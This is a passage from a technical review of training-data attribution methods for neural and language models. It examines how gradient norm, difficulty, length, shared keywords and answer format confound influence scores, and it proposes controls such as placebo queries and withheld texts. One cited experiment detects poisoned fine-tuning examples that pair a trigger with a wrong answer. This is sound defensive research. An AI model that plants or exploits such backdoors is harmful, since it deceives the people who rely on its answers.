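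For each of 100 test digits, Barshan and colleagues tested this by removing the top training image chosen by each method and retraining the logistic regression.

| Method | Rise in the query's loss | Distance the parameters moved | Overall change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF, first version | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

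The images chosen by the influence function had a larger average effect on the query than those chosen by RelatIF, but the standard errors are about 0.0025, so the difference could be chance. The side effects differed much more clearly. Removing the influence function's choices moved the parameters about ten times as far as removing RelatIF's, and changed the losses on the training set about eleven times as much. Those images affected the query partly because they had a large effect on the model as a whole.

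For neural networks and larger groups of examples, normalising can even improve predictions of what removal does. Hammoudeh and Lowd ranked ordinary CIFAR-10 images by their influence on one test image, removed different fractions from the top of the ranking and retrained 20 networks each time. At every fraction, removing images by the normalised rankings caused at least as many errors on the test image as removing them by the original rankings. A plausible reason is that similar, well-learned images have small gradients individually but a large effect together.

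Normalising the scores makes hardly any difference for image generators. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) compared plain and normalised scores using the linear datamodeling score on two small datasets, CIFAR-2 (two classes of photographs) and ArtBench-2 (two styles of painting).

| Plain method | Normalised version | CIFAR-2, test images | ArtBench-2, generated images |
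|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | Cosine similarity | 0.051 → 0.049 | 0.102 → 0.107 |
| TracIn | GAS | 0.055 → 0.052 | 0.139 → 0.143 |
| TRAK | RelatIF | 0.236 → 0.234 | 0.200 → 0.198 |
| TRAK | Normalised influence function | 0.236 → 0.215 | 0.200 → 0.199 |

Only the drop from 0.236 to 0.215 is clearly larger than the margin of error. If the norms carried important information about influence, removing them should have lowered the scores, and if they were mostly noise, it should have raised them. Perhaps the norms in these datasets don't vary much. Normalising within an example can still help. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) rescales each image's gradients across noise strengths before averaging them, which improved both its own method, DAS, and D-TRAK.

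Results from music generators fit the idea that gradient norms sometimes vary too little to matter. Han and colleagues averaged each training clip's scores over 480 generated pieces to find clips that ranked highly for everything. These averages accounted for between 11% and 40% of the variation in gradient dot product scores, depending on the model, and almost the same share with cosine similarity. They had little relation to gradient norm, with rank correlations of at most 0.15 in absolute value for the dot product. They depended instead on how closely a clip's gradient matched a direction shared by the generated pieces' gradients.

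Dividing by the norm leaves every angle unchanged, so it can't remove a shared direction. This shared component also reflects a real influence. When Han and colleagues removed the 10% of clips with the highest average scores and fine-tuned again, the generated pieces became less likely under all four models than after a random removal. These clips influence the model as a whole, and therefore each output, but they don't explain why one piece differs from another.

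The strongest evidence for normalising gradients still comes from Chang and colleagues' search through a language model's pretraining set. Scaling the gradients to equal length turned a nearly useless ranking into one that beat keyword search.

The norm becomes a bigger problem when a model is trained to raise the score. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a model for writing problems whose gradients match a reference gradient. If the match is measured by a dot product, the model can get more reward by making gradients longer without improving their direction. *CompassPlay* compared dot-product and cosine-similarity rewards in two runs with the same seed. On problems from outside the training domain, the dot product led at first, but over the last quarter of training, cosine similarity averaged 48.1% accuracy and the dot product 45.2%. With only one run of each, some of this gap may be due to chance.

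Whether the score should include the gradient norm depends on its purpose. Including the norm helps to find the example whose removal would change an answer most, or to find mislabelled data. When the aim is to find where a particular answer came from, the norm is a confound, because it promotes examples that would rank highly for almost any query. Berdoz and colleagues pursue this second aim with DABGO, but its score doesn't correct for norm or difficulty. Ranking the training examples by norm alone would show how much of such a method's success comes from the norm.

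### The same problem in membership inference

Research on membership inference met this problem earlier. A simple test guesses that a model trained on a text if its loss on the text is low, but a low loss may just mean that the text is easy. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, correct for this by subtracting the average score from *reference models*, which they train on similar data. With the negative loss as the score, the calibrated version is

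$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\ell(z,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]-\ell(z,\theta).$$

If the bread recipe has a loss of 1.80 under both the model and the reference, its calibrated score is 0. A page of boat times with a loss of 2.10 under the model and 2.60 under the reference scores 0.50, which suggests that the model trained on it, even though its loss under the model is higher than the recipe's.

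On CIFAR-10, Watson and colleagues found that calibration raised the chance that a random training image outscored a random unseen one from 0.676 to 0.731 when they used losses, and from 0.678 to 0.787 when they used gradient norms. On ImageNet, however, calibration lowered the gradient-norm figure from 0.540 to 0.511. They also tried a reference that took less compute, which they made by training the original model further on other data so that it forgot some of its training examples. This gave most of the benefit on CIFAR-10.

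Correcting for difficulty by subtracting a reference loss doesn't carry over directly to attribution. A loss-change score already subtracts the original model's loss, which removes the example's baseline difficulty. The score still depends on how sensitive the example's loss is to the perturbation. This sensitivity multiplies the score, so subtracting a single reference loss can't cancel it.

He, Yang and colleagues (2024) later found in *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* that calibration also creates errors. They looked at images that a model had not trained on and predicted badly. Their high losses alone would have ruled them out as training images, but calibration sharply raised the scores of about half of them. For example, an image with a loss of 2 under the model and 9 under the reference has a calibrated score of 7, far above that of most training images. He and colleagues attribute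 these errors to reference data that only partly represents the wider population, and to chance differences between any two trained models.

They solve this by training a small classifier on the raw and calibrated scores together. On CIFAR-10, it identified 5.1% of the training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of unseen ones, about 2.5 times the detection rate of a leading earlier attack. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) also keeps both scores, because easy training examples can look like difficult unseen ones after calibration.

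Normalised attribution scores can be wrong in a similar way. When an example's gradient is almost zero, rounding errors and other noise can determine its direction, and dividing by the norm magnifies them. A developer can spot these examples by keeping both the raw loss change and the cosine, because the cosine will be high even though the loss barely changed.

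## How do length, wording and answer format distort the score?

Difficulty and gradient norm distort scores for both images and texts. Texts add other confounds, because a text's loss is an average over its tokens and unrelated texts can share words, templates or ways of answering a question. Almost all the evidence comes from gradient-based methods. Much of it, though not all, should also apply to loss-change scores, because a small loss change is a product of gradients.

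### Long and short texts

Suppose the page of boat times has 500 tokens, and unlearning the query raises the loss on five of them by 1 each. The page's average loss rises by only $5/500=0.01$, because the average includes the 495 tokens whose loss didn't change.

The average loss change per token is noisier for short texts. Suppose fine-tuning changes the loss on each token of an unrelated text by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. If these changes are independent, their average over $T$ tokens has a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt T$. This is 0.022 for a 20-token photo caption but only 0.004 for a 500-token page. Unrelated captions will therefore be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, and ranking by absolute value will put both groups at the top.

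Summing the changes instead of averaging them favours long texts. The page then scores 5, but the noise in an unrelated text grows as $\sqrt T$. The table shows the chance that a single unrelated text outranks the page.

| Length of the unrelated text | Average over tokens | Sum over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 33% | almost 0 |
| 500 tokens | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 2,000 tokens | almost 0 | 13% |

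Dividing the sum by $\sqrt T$ would make the chance 1.3% at every length if the changes were independent. Berdoz and colleagues avoid the problem by cutting their training text into blocks of 256 tokens. This doesn't prevent dilution, since five decisive tokens count for only about a fiftieth of a block's score.

Gradient-based methods show both biases. Chang and colleagues sum over tokens, which favours long passages. Even after they scaled the gradients to equal magnitude, their search sometimes returned repetitive pages. When the model wrongly answered that "Présent" is an English word, one of the top results was a page containing many copies of a notice that lists the languages an entry is available in. They suspect that many weakly relevant statements can add up to a high score.

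Averaging had the opposite effect in *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which selects the 5% of a pool of instruction data that best matches a few examples of a target task. They adopted cosine similarity because the plain dot product was choosing very short answers. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* mistakenly says it was choosing long ones. The table gives the average length of the selected answers in tokens, followed by the trained model's score on the task.

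| Target task | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 105; 46.5 | 11; 47.3 | 15; 50.2 |
| TydiQA (short answers from a passage) | 105; 52.7 | 20; 52.3 | 44; 56.2 |
| BBH (step-by-step reasoning) | 105; 38.9 | 19; 37.4 | 101; 41.5 |

Xia and colleagues offer a simple model of why short answers have large gradients. If each token's gradient is a shared vector $\mu$ plus independent noise of typical length $\sigma$, the average over $T$ tokens has an expected squared norm of

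$$\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{T}.$$

If a text's gradient is the average of its token gradients, and each of those is a shared vector $\mu$ plus independent noise of size $\sigma$, then with $\lVert\mu\rVert=1$ and $\sigma=10$ its norm is about 3.3 for ten tokens and 1.4 for a hundred. Cosine similarity can't remove every effect of length under these assumptions, because noise changes the gradient's direction as well as its norm. The gradient's cosine with $\mu$ is only about 0.3 for ten tokens, compared with 0.7 for a hundred. The noise may not be independent, however, because the tokens of a text are related in meaning.

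*Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether answer length still affected LESS's cosine scores across seven target tasks, from coding to general knowledge. Among six of the tasks, those with longer answers received less influence on average, with a correlation of −0.769. The seventh, a test of following instructions, didn't fit the pattern. Across individual questions the correlation was only −0.083, and no single task showed a clear negative trend.

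*Form Over Content* cites this as evidence that influence tracks the length of the answer, but the evidence is weak. With six points, chance alone produces a correlation this strong about 7% of the time, and tasks with short answers also differ from the others in format. The lengths are also those of the queries, not the training examples. A query's length is the same for every training example we score, so it can't change how they rank for that query. It matters when we compare or add scores across queries. Dai and colleagues therefore rescaled each query's scores to the same mean and spread before selecting data, which raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 45.6% when they selected 10% of the pool.

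### The few tokens that matter

Yu and colleagues measured dilution directly with their Controlled Attribution Benchmark. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so the only possible sources were documents they had written. In one task, each made-up function always returns the same value, and documents of 109 to 170 words explain this in styles ranging from a tutorial to a cheat sheet. The query asks for the function's output, using a phrase that appears in none of these documents. In the other task, a rule sends objects to one of two queues based on a single property, such as whether a suitcase is torn.

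A method's recall is the share of a fact's $N$ documents that it places in its top $N$. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with fifty. EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45, and every other gradient-based method stayed below 0.35. On the queue task, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32.

The researchers then added *distractors*, single lines that copy the wording of the query but describe a different function. These reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and lowered EK-FAC's.

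To find the cause, they split each document's score into contributions from its tokens. The contributions that mattered came from a few tokens, such as those naming the outcome of a rule, and averaging over the whole document buried them. The usual loss made this worse through the factor $1-p$ in its gradient, which almost vanishes for tokens the model has learned. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss on each token with the negative log-odds,

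$$\ell_{\text{odds}}=-\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \nabla\ell=(1-p)\,\nabla\ell_{\text{odds}}.$$

The new gradient points in the same direction as the old one for each token but lacks the shrinking factor. They also averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. For the plain gradient dot product, with fifty documents per fact and distractors, recall changed as follows:

| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
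|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Average recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points across the six methods to which both changes applied. In one example from the queue task, the log-odds loss alone moved a correct document from rank 1,499 to rank 12 out of 1,500. The usual loss had given the highest scores to the names of objects, while the log-odds loss gave them to the words for the correct queue.

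When distractors are included, some of the improvement from averaging only the top ten tokens may come from correcting for length. A distractor is one line long and ends in the same answer as the fact it imitates, so the answer makes up much more of the distractor's average than it does in a 140-word document. Averaging only the top ten tokens reduces this difference. But recall also improved without distractors, so length can't explain all of the improvement.

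The log-odds loss also improved attribution when tested by retraining. On the fact-tracing benchmark that Akyürek and colleagues introduced, Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. When they removed the most documents, the drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK with the log-odds loss. With both changes, it grew from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Choosing the top ten tokens made little difference here, at most six points in either direction.

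The gains from the new loss are consistent with the low-loss penalty that Hammoudeh and Lowd described, since the log-odds loss restores weight to tokens the model has already learned. Choosing how many tokens to keep is harder, because the queue task needed more than the function task, and a developer working with real data has no correct answers for tuning the number. The benchmark also tests only one-token answers, for which the evidence is probably unusually concentrated.

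### Shared words and keyword search

Two texts can affect each other's loss just by sharing a word. A language model's output layer stores a vector for each token and computes the token's logit as the dot product of that vector with the model's internal state $h$. If the next token is "Mallaig" and the model gives it a probability of $p$, the gradient for Mallaig's vector is $-(1-p)h$. When a second text also continues with "Mallaig", with state $h'$ and probability $p'$, this vector alone contributes

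$$(1-p)(1-p')\,h\cdot h'$$

to the product of the two texts' gradients. With probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, the factor in front of $h\cdot h'$ is 0.375. If the second text continues with a different word and gives "Mallaig" a probability of 0.001, the factor is −0.00075. A hotel advertisement that names Mallaig could therefore score well without mentioning a ferry.

Rare words affect the score most. The model usually assigns them a low probability $p$, so $1-p$ is close to 1 and their loss can change more than that of a word like "of", which the model can often predict from context. BM25, a keyword-search ranking function, also gives rare words the most weight. An attribution method could therefore produce a sensible-looking ranking while doing little more than matching keywords, which BM25 does faster.

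BM25 does well at finding texts that state a fact. In Chang and colleagues' search of Wikipedia sentences, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.592, against 0.365 for TrackStar. Across the whole pretraining set, the figures were 0.687 and 0.338. BM25 also did well on the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, where function names and unusual properties identify the correct documents. Even on Berdoz and colleagues' own measure, it beat DABGO on Wikipedia when each method supplied only its top result, with a tail-patch score of 159.1% against 133.8%. They attribute this to the strong overlap in wording between the generated sentences and the training text.

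Gradient-based attribution does more than match keywords. In the tail-patch test, TrackStar's results raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.90 percentage points, compared with 0.52 for sentences annotated as stating the fact. Shared words can also be a real source of influence. For a prompt about the city where the athlete Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top result was about a professor also named Alemayehu. That text doesn't state the city, but a model that has learned to associate the name with Ethiopia could guess Addis Ababa.

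*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) changed names in the supporting texts, for example replacing Microsoft with Google, so that the model learned false facts and keyword search had fewer matching words to find. On a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the keyword search method BM25 then placed 30.5% of the supporting texts in its top 50, while gradient-based methods placed between 46.5% and 50.0%.

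The advantage didn't hold for every gradient-based method. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the plain gradient dot product scored 22.6%, compared with 31.3% for BM25. Gradient cosine similarity scored 62.6%, almost the same as the 62.5% from comparing the model's internal representations of the texts.

Jiao and colleagues also found that gradient-based methods confuse texts that are similar in style. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and searched for them using other unsafe examples as queries. A second version added safe refusals of harmful requests, which resemble the unsafe conversations but have the opposite intent. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, adding the refusals lowered the score for gradient cosine similarity from 0.686 to 0.510 and for the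 dot product from 0.550 to 0.302. The score for Wildguard, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817.

### Format against content

Xia and colleagues say that LESS finds examples of the reasoning a task needs, beyond surface cues such as its topic or language. *Form Over Content* tests this interpretation by varying task and answer format separately. It takes five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and predicting the output of code, and puts each into seven formats:

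- True/False and Yes/No, which ask for a binary judgement.
- Four options labelled A–D, 1–4, W–Z or a–d.
- JSON, a structured data format in which the answer is a labelled field.

This gives 35 datasets, and the researchers took 64 examples from each. They computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone and left out the model's vectors for individual tokens, so that shared vocabulary in those vectors couldn't produce the result. They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from two datasets. Because noise in individual gradients lowers these averages, they corrected each one:

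$$\tilde c(A,B)=\frac{\hat c(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\,c_B}},$$

where $\hat c(A,B)$ is the average between datasets $A$ and $B$, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the averages within each dataset.

Format affected similarity more than task did in all eight models tested, from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, and at every stage of training the researchers examined. Different benchmarks in the same format had a corrected similarity of about 0.4. The same benchmark in formats from different groups had a similarity of about 0, no higher than datasets that shared neither task nor type of format. So a mathematics question with options A–D resembled a trivia question with options A–D more than it resembled its own True/False version.

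They also examined the LESS-selected data released by Xia and colleagues. In the data selected for MMLU, answers consisting of an option letter were 3.7 times as common as in the whole pool. Step-by-step reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the data for BBH, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the data for TydiQA. The labels came from simple rules, which matched a human's labels on 27 of 30 examples. A broader definition of reasoning lowered the BBH figure to 1.7.

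Letter answers had the largest ratio of selection share to pool share, at 3.7, but this overstates their role because they rose only from 0.9% of the pool to about 3% of the MMLU selection. The share of long answers changed more, falling from 68% of the pool to roughly 14% of the selection.

A score that favours training examples in the same format as the test may still reflect real influence. The researchers acknowledge that data in the right format often does improve benchmark scores, so their results challenge only the explanation for LESS's success. Training on letter answers teaches a model to answer with a letter, which is part of what MMLU tests. Format becomes a confound when a score overstates its effect relative to retraining, as happened with UnTrac in Isonuma and Titov's experiment, or when someone reads the score as evidence of shared knowledge.

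The result may also be weaker for ordinary pretraining text, where the loss covers every token, including those that state the facts. When the loss covers only an answer letter such as "B", the subject matter can affect the gradient only through the choice of letter.

### How far this carries over to loss changes

Length effects carry over most directly, because the loss is the same average over tokens. Opposed fine-tunes don't help with dilution, shared words or format, because all three affect the score through the slope of the loss.

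Loss-change methods could also use both of Yu and colleagues' remedies without computing any training gradients. The forward passes give each token's probability under both models, and the change in its log-odds can be calculated from these. If the correct token's logit falls by 1 and the others stay the same, its log-odds fall by 1 whatever its original probability, so easy and difficult tokens count equally. However, for tokens the model predicts almost perfectly, rounding errors could be larger than the real change.

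Keeping only the top ten tokens would raise the score of the page of boat times from 0.01 to about 0.63 in the example with random noise. It would also bring back a bias towards long texts, because a longer text is more likely to contain large changes by chance. An unrelated text would score about 0.24 if it had 500 tokens and about 0.08 if it had 20. Yu and colleagues tested these remedies only on gradient-based methods, so the claim that the remedies would also help with loss changes is a prediction.

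The format result carries over less exactly. A small, plain unlearning step on a multiple-choice question should, on average, change the loss on other multiple-choice questions more than on the same question in JSON, because the loss change includes the same cosine between gradients. Weighting the step by the Fisher matrix changes the angles between gradients, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. LESS's selections were skewed even though it adjusts training gradients the way Adam does, so reweighting the parameters doesn't reliably remove the effect. The gradients don't describe longer unlearning, which may damage the model's ability to use a format, or to write fluently at all, before it removes a particular fact.

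The figure of 0.4 also describes the average directions of whole datasets, after the correction for noise. If the average cosine within each dataset is 0.1, two individual examples in the same format would have an expected cosine of only 0.04. For a single query, other differences between training examples could easily outweigh that. Adding up scores over hundreds of queries in the same format tends to cancel the accidental differences but not the effect of the shared format, so totals for whole datasets are more exposed to this confound than the ranking for one answer.

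## Which controls separate influence from the confounds?

An attribution method can score far above chance without detecting any influence. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows this with BehaviorTrace, a set of tests built around a behaviour with a known cause. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, writes four answers, or *rollouts*, to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

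Nautiyal first used ten examples to teach the model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT", then trained it with reinforcement learning for a thousand steps. During the first 200 steps, rollouts containing "QZXBT" earned a bonus if they belonged to a randomly chosen half. An attribution method should find the rollouts that earned the bonus. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without these rollouts weakened the behaviour on all three random seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

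Each method selects as many rollouts as there are correct ones. The table gives the share of its selection that is correct.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the gradient of the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| Gradient norm alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Expected by chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The cosine method does more than four times as well as chance, but so does the gradient norm, which doesn't use the behaviour. This is because GRPO, the training algorithm, compares the rollouts for one prompt, and the model learns nothing if their rewards are all equal. The bonus makes rewards unequal, so steps with a bonus tend to have larger gradients. Both rankings mostly find the steps in which the model learned something. Picking rollouts at random from the early steps with a nonzero gradient would have done better than either, scoring 0.472,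 0.468 and 0.432.

Nautiyal recorded one gradient per step in this test, so no method could distinguish rollouts within a step. A second test used separate gradients for newly generated rollouts and measured how often a rollout with "QZXBT" outranked one without it from the same group, where 0.5 is chance. The main confound was fluency, the average log-probability that the model gives to a rollout's tokens. By this stage 82% to 93% of rollouts contained "QZXBT", so the model gave low probability to those without it. On seed 2, fluency alone scored 0.724, gradient norm 0.721 and the cosine method 0.669.

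Nautiyal then subtracted the part of each score that fluency could predict:

| Ranking, adjusted for fluency | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the gradient of the behaviour | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient norm alone | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

The cosine method beats the norm on seed 1 but does worse on two other seeds. The seed-1 win is fragile, because a second set of rollouts from the same model lowered the cosine score from 0.624 to 0.526.

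These tests used gradients, but loss-change scores need similar controls because a small loss change is a product of gradients. Berdoz and colleagues' comparisons for DABGO don't show how well a ranking by loss or gradient norm would have done.

### Rankings that ignore the query

The simplest control is to rank the training examples by original loss, by gradient norm and by length, and put each ranking through the same test as the attribution method. For a loss-change method, loss and length are available without extra computation. If the method doesn't beat the best of these rankings, its result isn't evidence that it detects anything specific to the query.

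An attribution method can easily beat a control that ranks examples by gradient norm alone. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions, some of which combined a trigger with a wrong answer. They measured how well each method found these poisoned examples by the area under its precision-recall curve. Gradient norm scored 0.115, barely above random selection's 0.105, while the best version of TracIn scored 0.872. Large gradients therefore can't explain TracIn's success in that experiment.

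Retesting the method among examples with similar gradient norms is more informative than checking whether it beats the simple rankings. A score that mixes influence with gradient norm could beat norm alone and still be confounded. A score could also lose to the simple rankings despite containing some influence, because influential examples may have large gradients.

The best possible result on the test also needs to be well above chance, so that a good method can stand out. In Nautiyal's first test, among the early steps that changed the model, chance was between 0.43 and 0.47, and the best possible result was only 0.55 to 0.58. Every method, including random selection, came within about 0.03 of chance. Calculating the best possible result in advance would show that the test can't distinguish a good method from a bad one.

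### Does the ranking depend on the query?

Another quick check is to score the training set for several unrelated queries and compare the rankings. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, measured the average absolute correlation between the scores for different queries. They had linear datamodeling scores from retraining for a model that generates piano music:

| Method | Linear datamodeling score | Correlation between queries |
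|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.318 | 0.022 |
| TracIn | 0.149 | 0.106 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.089 | 0.129 |

Methods whose scores were less similar across queries better predicted the results of retraining. With only four methods, the ranking by dissimilarity would exactly match the ranking by predictive accuracy by chance one time in 24. The researchers report that all four of their diagnostics give this order, but two of the diagnostics rank the dot product ahead of the cosine.

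Normalising gradients doesn't guarantee that the ranking depends on the query. In one stage of a larger audio generator, gradient cosine scores had a correlation of 0.997 across 7,148 queries. The top-ranked tracks were 29.56 standard deviations more alike in timbre than random tracks, but this figure fell to −7.57 when the researchers removed the pattern common to all queries. The original figure came from one fixed group of tracks that ranked highly for nearly every query, so it doesn't show that the method traces timbre.

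Low correlation isn't enough, however, because random scores would also pass this check. With the 5,000 training segments in the piano benchmark, their average absolute correlation would be about 0.011, lower than that of any of the four methods.

Loss-change methods can have the same problem, as AbU's overlapping lists of top images showed. In the same comparison, Serrà and colleagues found that Forward-INF's lists for different queries shared 10.9% of their images on CIFAR10, about five times the overlap between random lists. On the other two datasets, the overlap was about 3%.

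### Placebo queries

A *placebo query* is an unrelated text that resembles the query in length and loss. We run the same fine-tuning on many placebos and record each training example's score for each one. These scores show how strongly the example reacts to fine-tuning on texts it has nothing to do with. If $\bar s(z)$ is their average and $\mathrm{sd}(z)$ is their standard deviation, the corrected score is a z-score:

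$$\tilde s(z,q)=\frac{s(z,q)-\bar s(z)}{\mathrm{sd}(z)}.$$

For a small ascent step, the original score is $\gamma\lVert g_q\rVert\lVert g_z\rVert\cos\varphi_q$, where $\varphi_q$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the placebos have gradients as long as the query's, the factor $\gamma\lVert g_q\rVert\lVert g_z\rVert$ appears in all three terms and cancels:

$$\tilde s(z,q)=\frac{\cos\varphi_q-\overline{\cos\varphi}}{\mathrm{sd}(\cos\varphi)}.$$

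The correction therefore removes the effect of the example's gradient norm without computing the norm. Subtracting the average removes any tendency of the example's loss to rise whenever the model changes, which is the problem with fragile texts. The correction also reduces the effect of length, because a short text with noisy scores has a large standard deviation.

The following invented numbers show the rise in loss on four training texts after unlearning the ferry sentence and after unlearning each of five placebos.

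| Training text | Ferry sentence | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled page | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0.850 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.5 |
| Page of boat times | 0.060 | 0.020 | −0.010 | 0.030 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 3.2 |
| Hotel advertisement | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 2.8 |
| Bread recipe | 0.001 | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.0 |

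The garbled page has by far the highest raw score, but its loss rises by 0.6 on average whichever text the model unlearns. Adjusting for what is usual for each page moves it from first place to third. The page of boat times moves up to first because its raw score, though modest, is unusually high for that page.

The hotel advertisement also scores highly, because it names Mallaig and none of the placebos do. Random placebos can't remove the effect of features that the query and a training text share but the placebos lack, such as rare words, topic or answer format. A placebo about a Mallaig fish market would show how much the name affects the advertisement's loss. Placebos about other ferry routes would remove the effect of ferry texts in general, which may or may not be desirable. No choice of placebos is neutral, because they set the baseline for the query's score.

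Five placebos are also too few. If scores for unrelated queries are normally distributed, about one unrelated text in 45 would get a z-score of 3.2 or more by chance. Among 20,000 unrelated texts, we should expect one to score above about 7 with ten placebos, or above about 4.3 with fifty. Each placebo requires another fine-tune and another pass over the training set, but later queries of similar length and loss can reuse the results. The fine-tunes should also change the model by similar amounts. If unlearning the placebos moves the parameters only half as far as unlearning the real query does, the real query will stand out for that reason alone.

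Applying placebo z-scores to loss changes is a recommendation, not an established method. The closest published test, in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, is on gradient-based attribution for music generators. Han and colleagues put the scores for each of 480 generated pieces on a common scale and subtracted each training clip's average score. They then subtracted a second average, taken over groups of pieces with similar scores, and removed the clips with the highest remaining scores for one prompt.

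After the models were fine-tuned again, the pieces from that prompt became less likely relative to other pieces in the same group. This held on average for all four models and both attribution methods. In the smallest MusicGen model, the extra drop in log-probability was 0.006 per token with the gradient dot product. The remainder therefore contains influence specific to a prompt. The experiment compared against random removal, so it doesn't show whether the corrected ranking beats the uncorrected one.

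The other deletion tests showed that the averages also reflected real influence on the model as a whole. Placebo correction is therefore appropriate for explaining why the model gave one answer and not another, but not for finding the data the model depends on most.

### Texts outside the training set

A text that the model never trained on can't have influenced it, so any high score for such a text is a false positive. If a developer sets aside some texts at random before training, their scores show how high a score can get without influence. Suppose that $m$ texts are set aside and $b$ of them score at least as high as a particular training example. The chance of such a high score without influence is then about

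$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+m}.$$

If four of 999 withheld texts match or beat the page of boat times, $p$ is 0.005. In a training set of a million texts, about 5,000 would reach the same level without any influence, so a large search needs a much stricter threshold.

This control is particularly useful for detecting scores that measure shared knowledge, because such scores would be as high for a withheld ferry timetable as for the one in the training set. The withheld texts must not be copies or near-copies of training texts, because the model would have learned their contents anyway.

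The formula assumes that a training text without influence on the query would score like a withheld text. This can be false because training lowers the loss on the texts the model has seen, and their loss may then change differently under any fine-tuning. A training text may therefore outscore every withheld text only because the model has memorised it well. Applying the placebo correction to both groups before comparing them should help, because it removes each text's general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

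Someone who downloads a finished model can't withhold texts from its training, but could use texts published afterwards instead. These may differ from the training data in topic, vocabulary and style, which could shift their scores. Using withheld texts to set a threshold for loss-change scores is another recommendation. Published work has used texts outside the training set mainly to study what influence scores respond to, or to test membership inference.

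### Regression and matched pairs

Regression estimates the score that an example would be expected to have given its loss, gradient norm, length and token rarity. The remainder becomes the new score. In its simplest form, the model is

$$s(z,q)=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{loss}+\beta_2\log\lVert g_z\rVert+\beta_3\log T+\beta_4\,\text{rarity}+\varepsilon(z),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\varepsilon(z)$ is the remainder. It needs only one set of scores, so it takes much less computation than placebos, but it corrects only for the confounds on the list.

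This version also fails to correct for gradient norm when scores have a sign. An unrelated text's gradient is about as likely to point slightly towards the query's gradient as slightly away from it, so the average score is close to zero at every norm. The regression then finds no relation between norm and score and subtracts nothing, although texts with large gradients fill both ends of the ranking. Because the norm affects the spread of the scores, we can fit a second regression that predicts $\log|s|$ from the same four properties, then divide each score by its predicted size.

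If the spread is proportional to the norm, this has the same effect as dividing by the gradient norm.

Matching avoids choosing a formula. For each high-scoring text, we look for an unrelated one with nearly the same loss, norm, length and token rarity, and check whether the first still scores higher. Many texts have no close match, especially when there are several properties to match. Nautiyal used both regression and matching to control for fluency alone. Matching left 87, 86 and 136 pairs of rollouts on the three seeds, so only the third met the target of 100. The regression was linear, so it may not have removed a nonlinear effect of fluency.

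Researchers who build their own data can make the matches exact, as *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* does by varying task and answer format separately. The 280 pairs of datasets that shared neither a task nor a type of format had an average similarity of −0.001, which confirmed that the measure was close to zero when there was no similarity to detect. For loss-change scores, a recommended control is regression or matching on all four properties together.

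### How a control can erase real influence

Training on a text changes its loss and gradient norm. The more the model learns from the text, the lower the text's loss usually becomes, so controlling for the final loss can remove part of the influence we want to measure.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model has memorised the page of boat times. The page's loss is 0.40, but it would be 2.60 under a model that never saw the page. Unlearning the ferry sentence raises the page's loss by 0.30. Most other texts with a loss near 0.40 are also memorised ferry pages, and their losses rise by 0.25 on average. Subtracting that average leaves the page with a score of only 0.05, which makes it look unimportant. For texts that would also have a loss near 2.60 under a model that never saw them, the loss rises by only 0.06. Subtracting that rise instead gives the page a score of 0.24.

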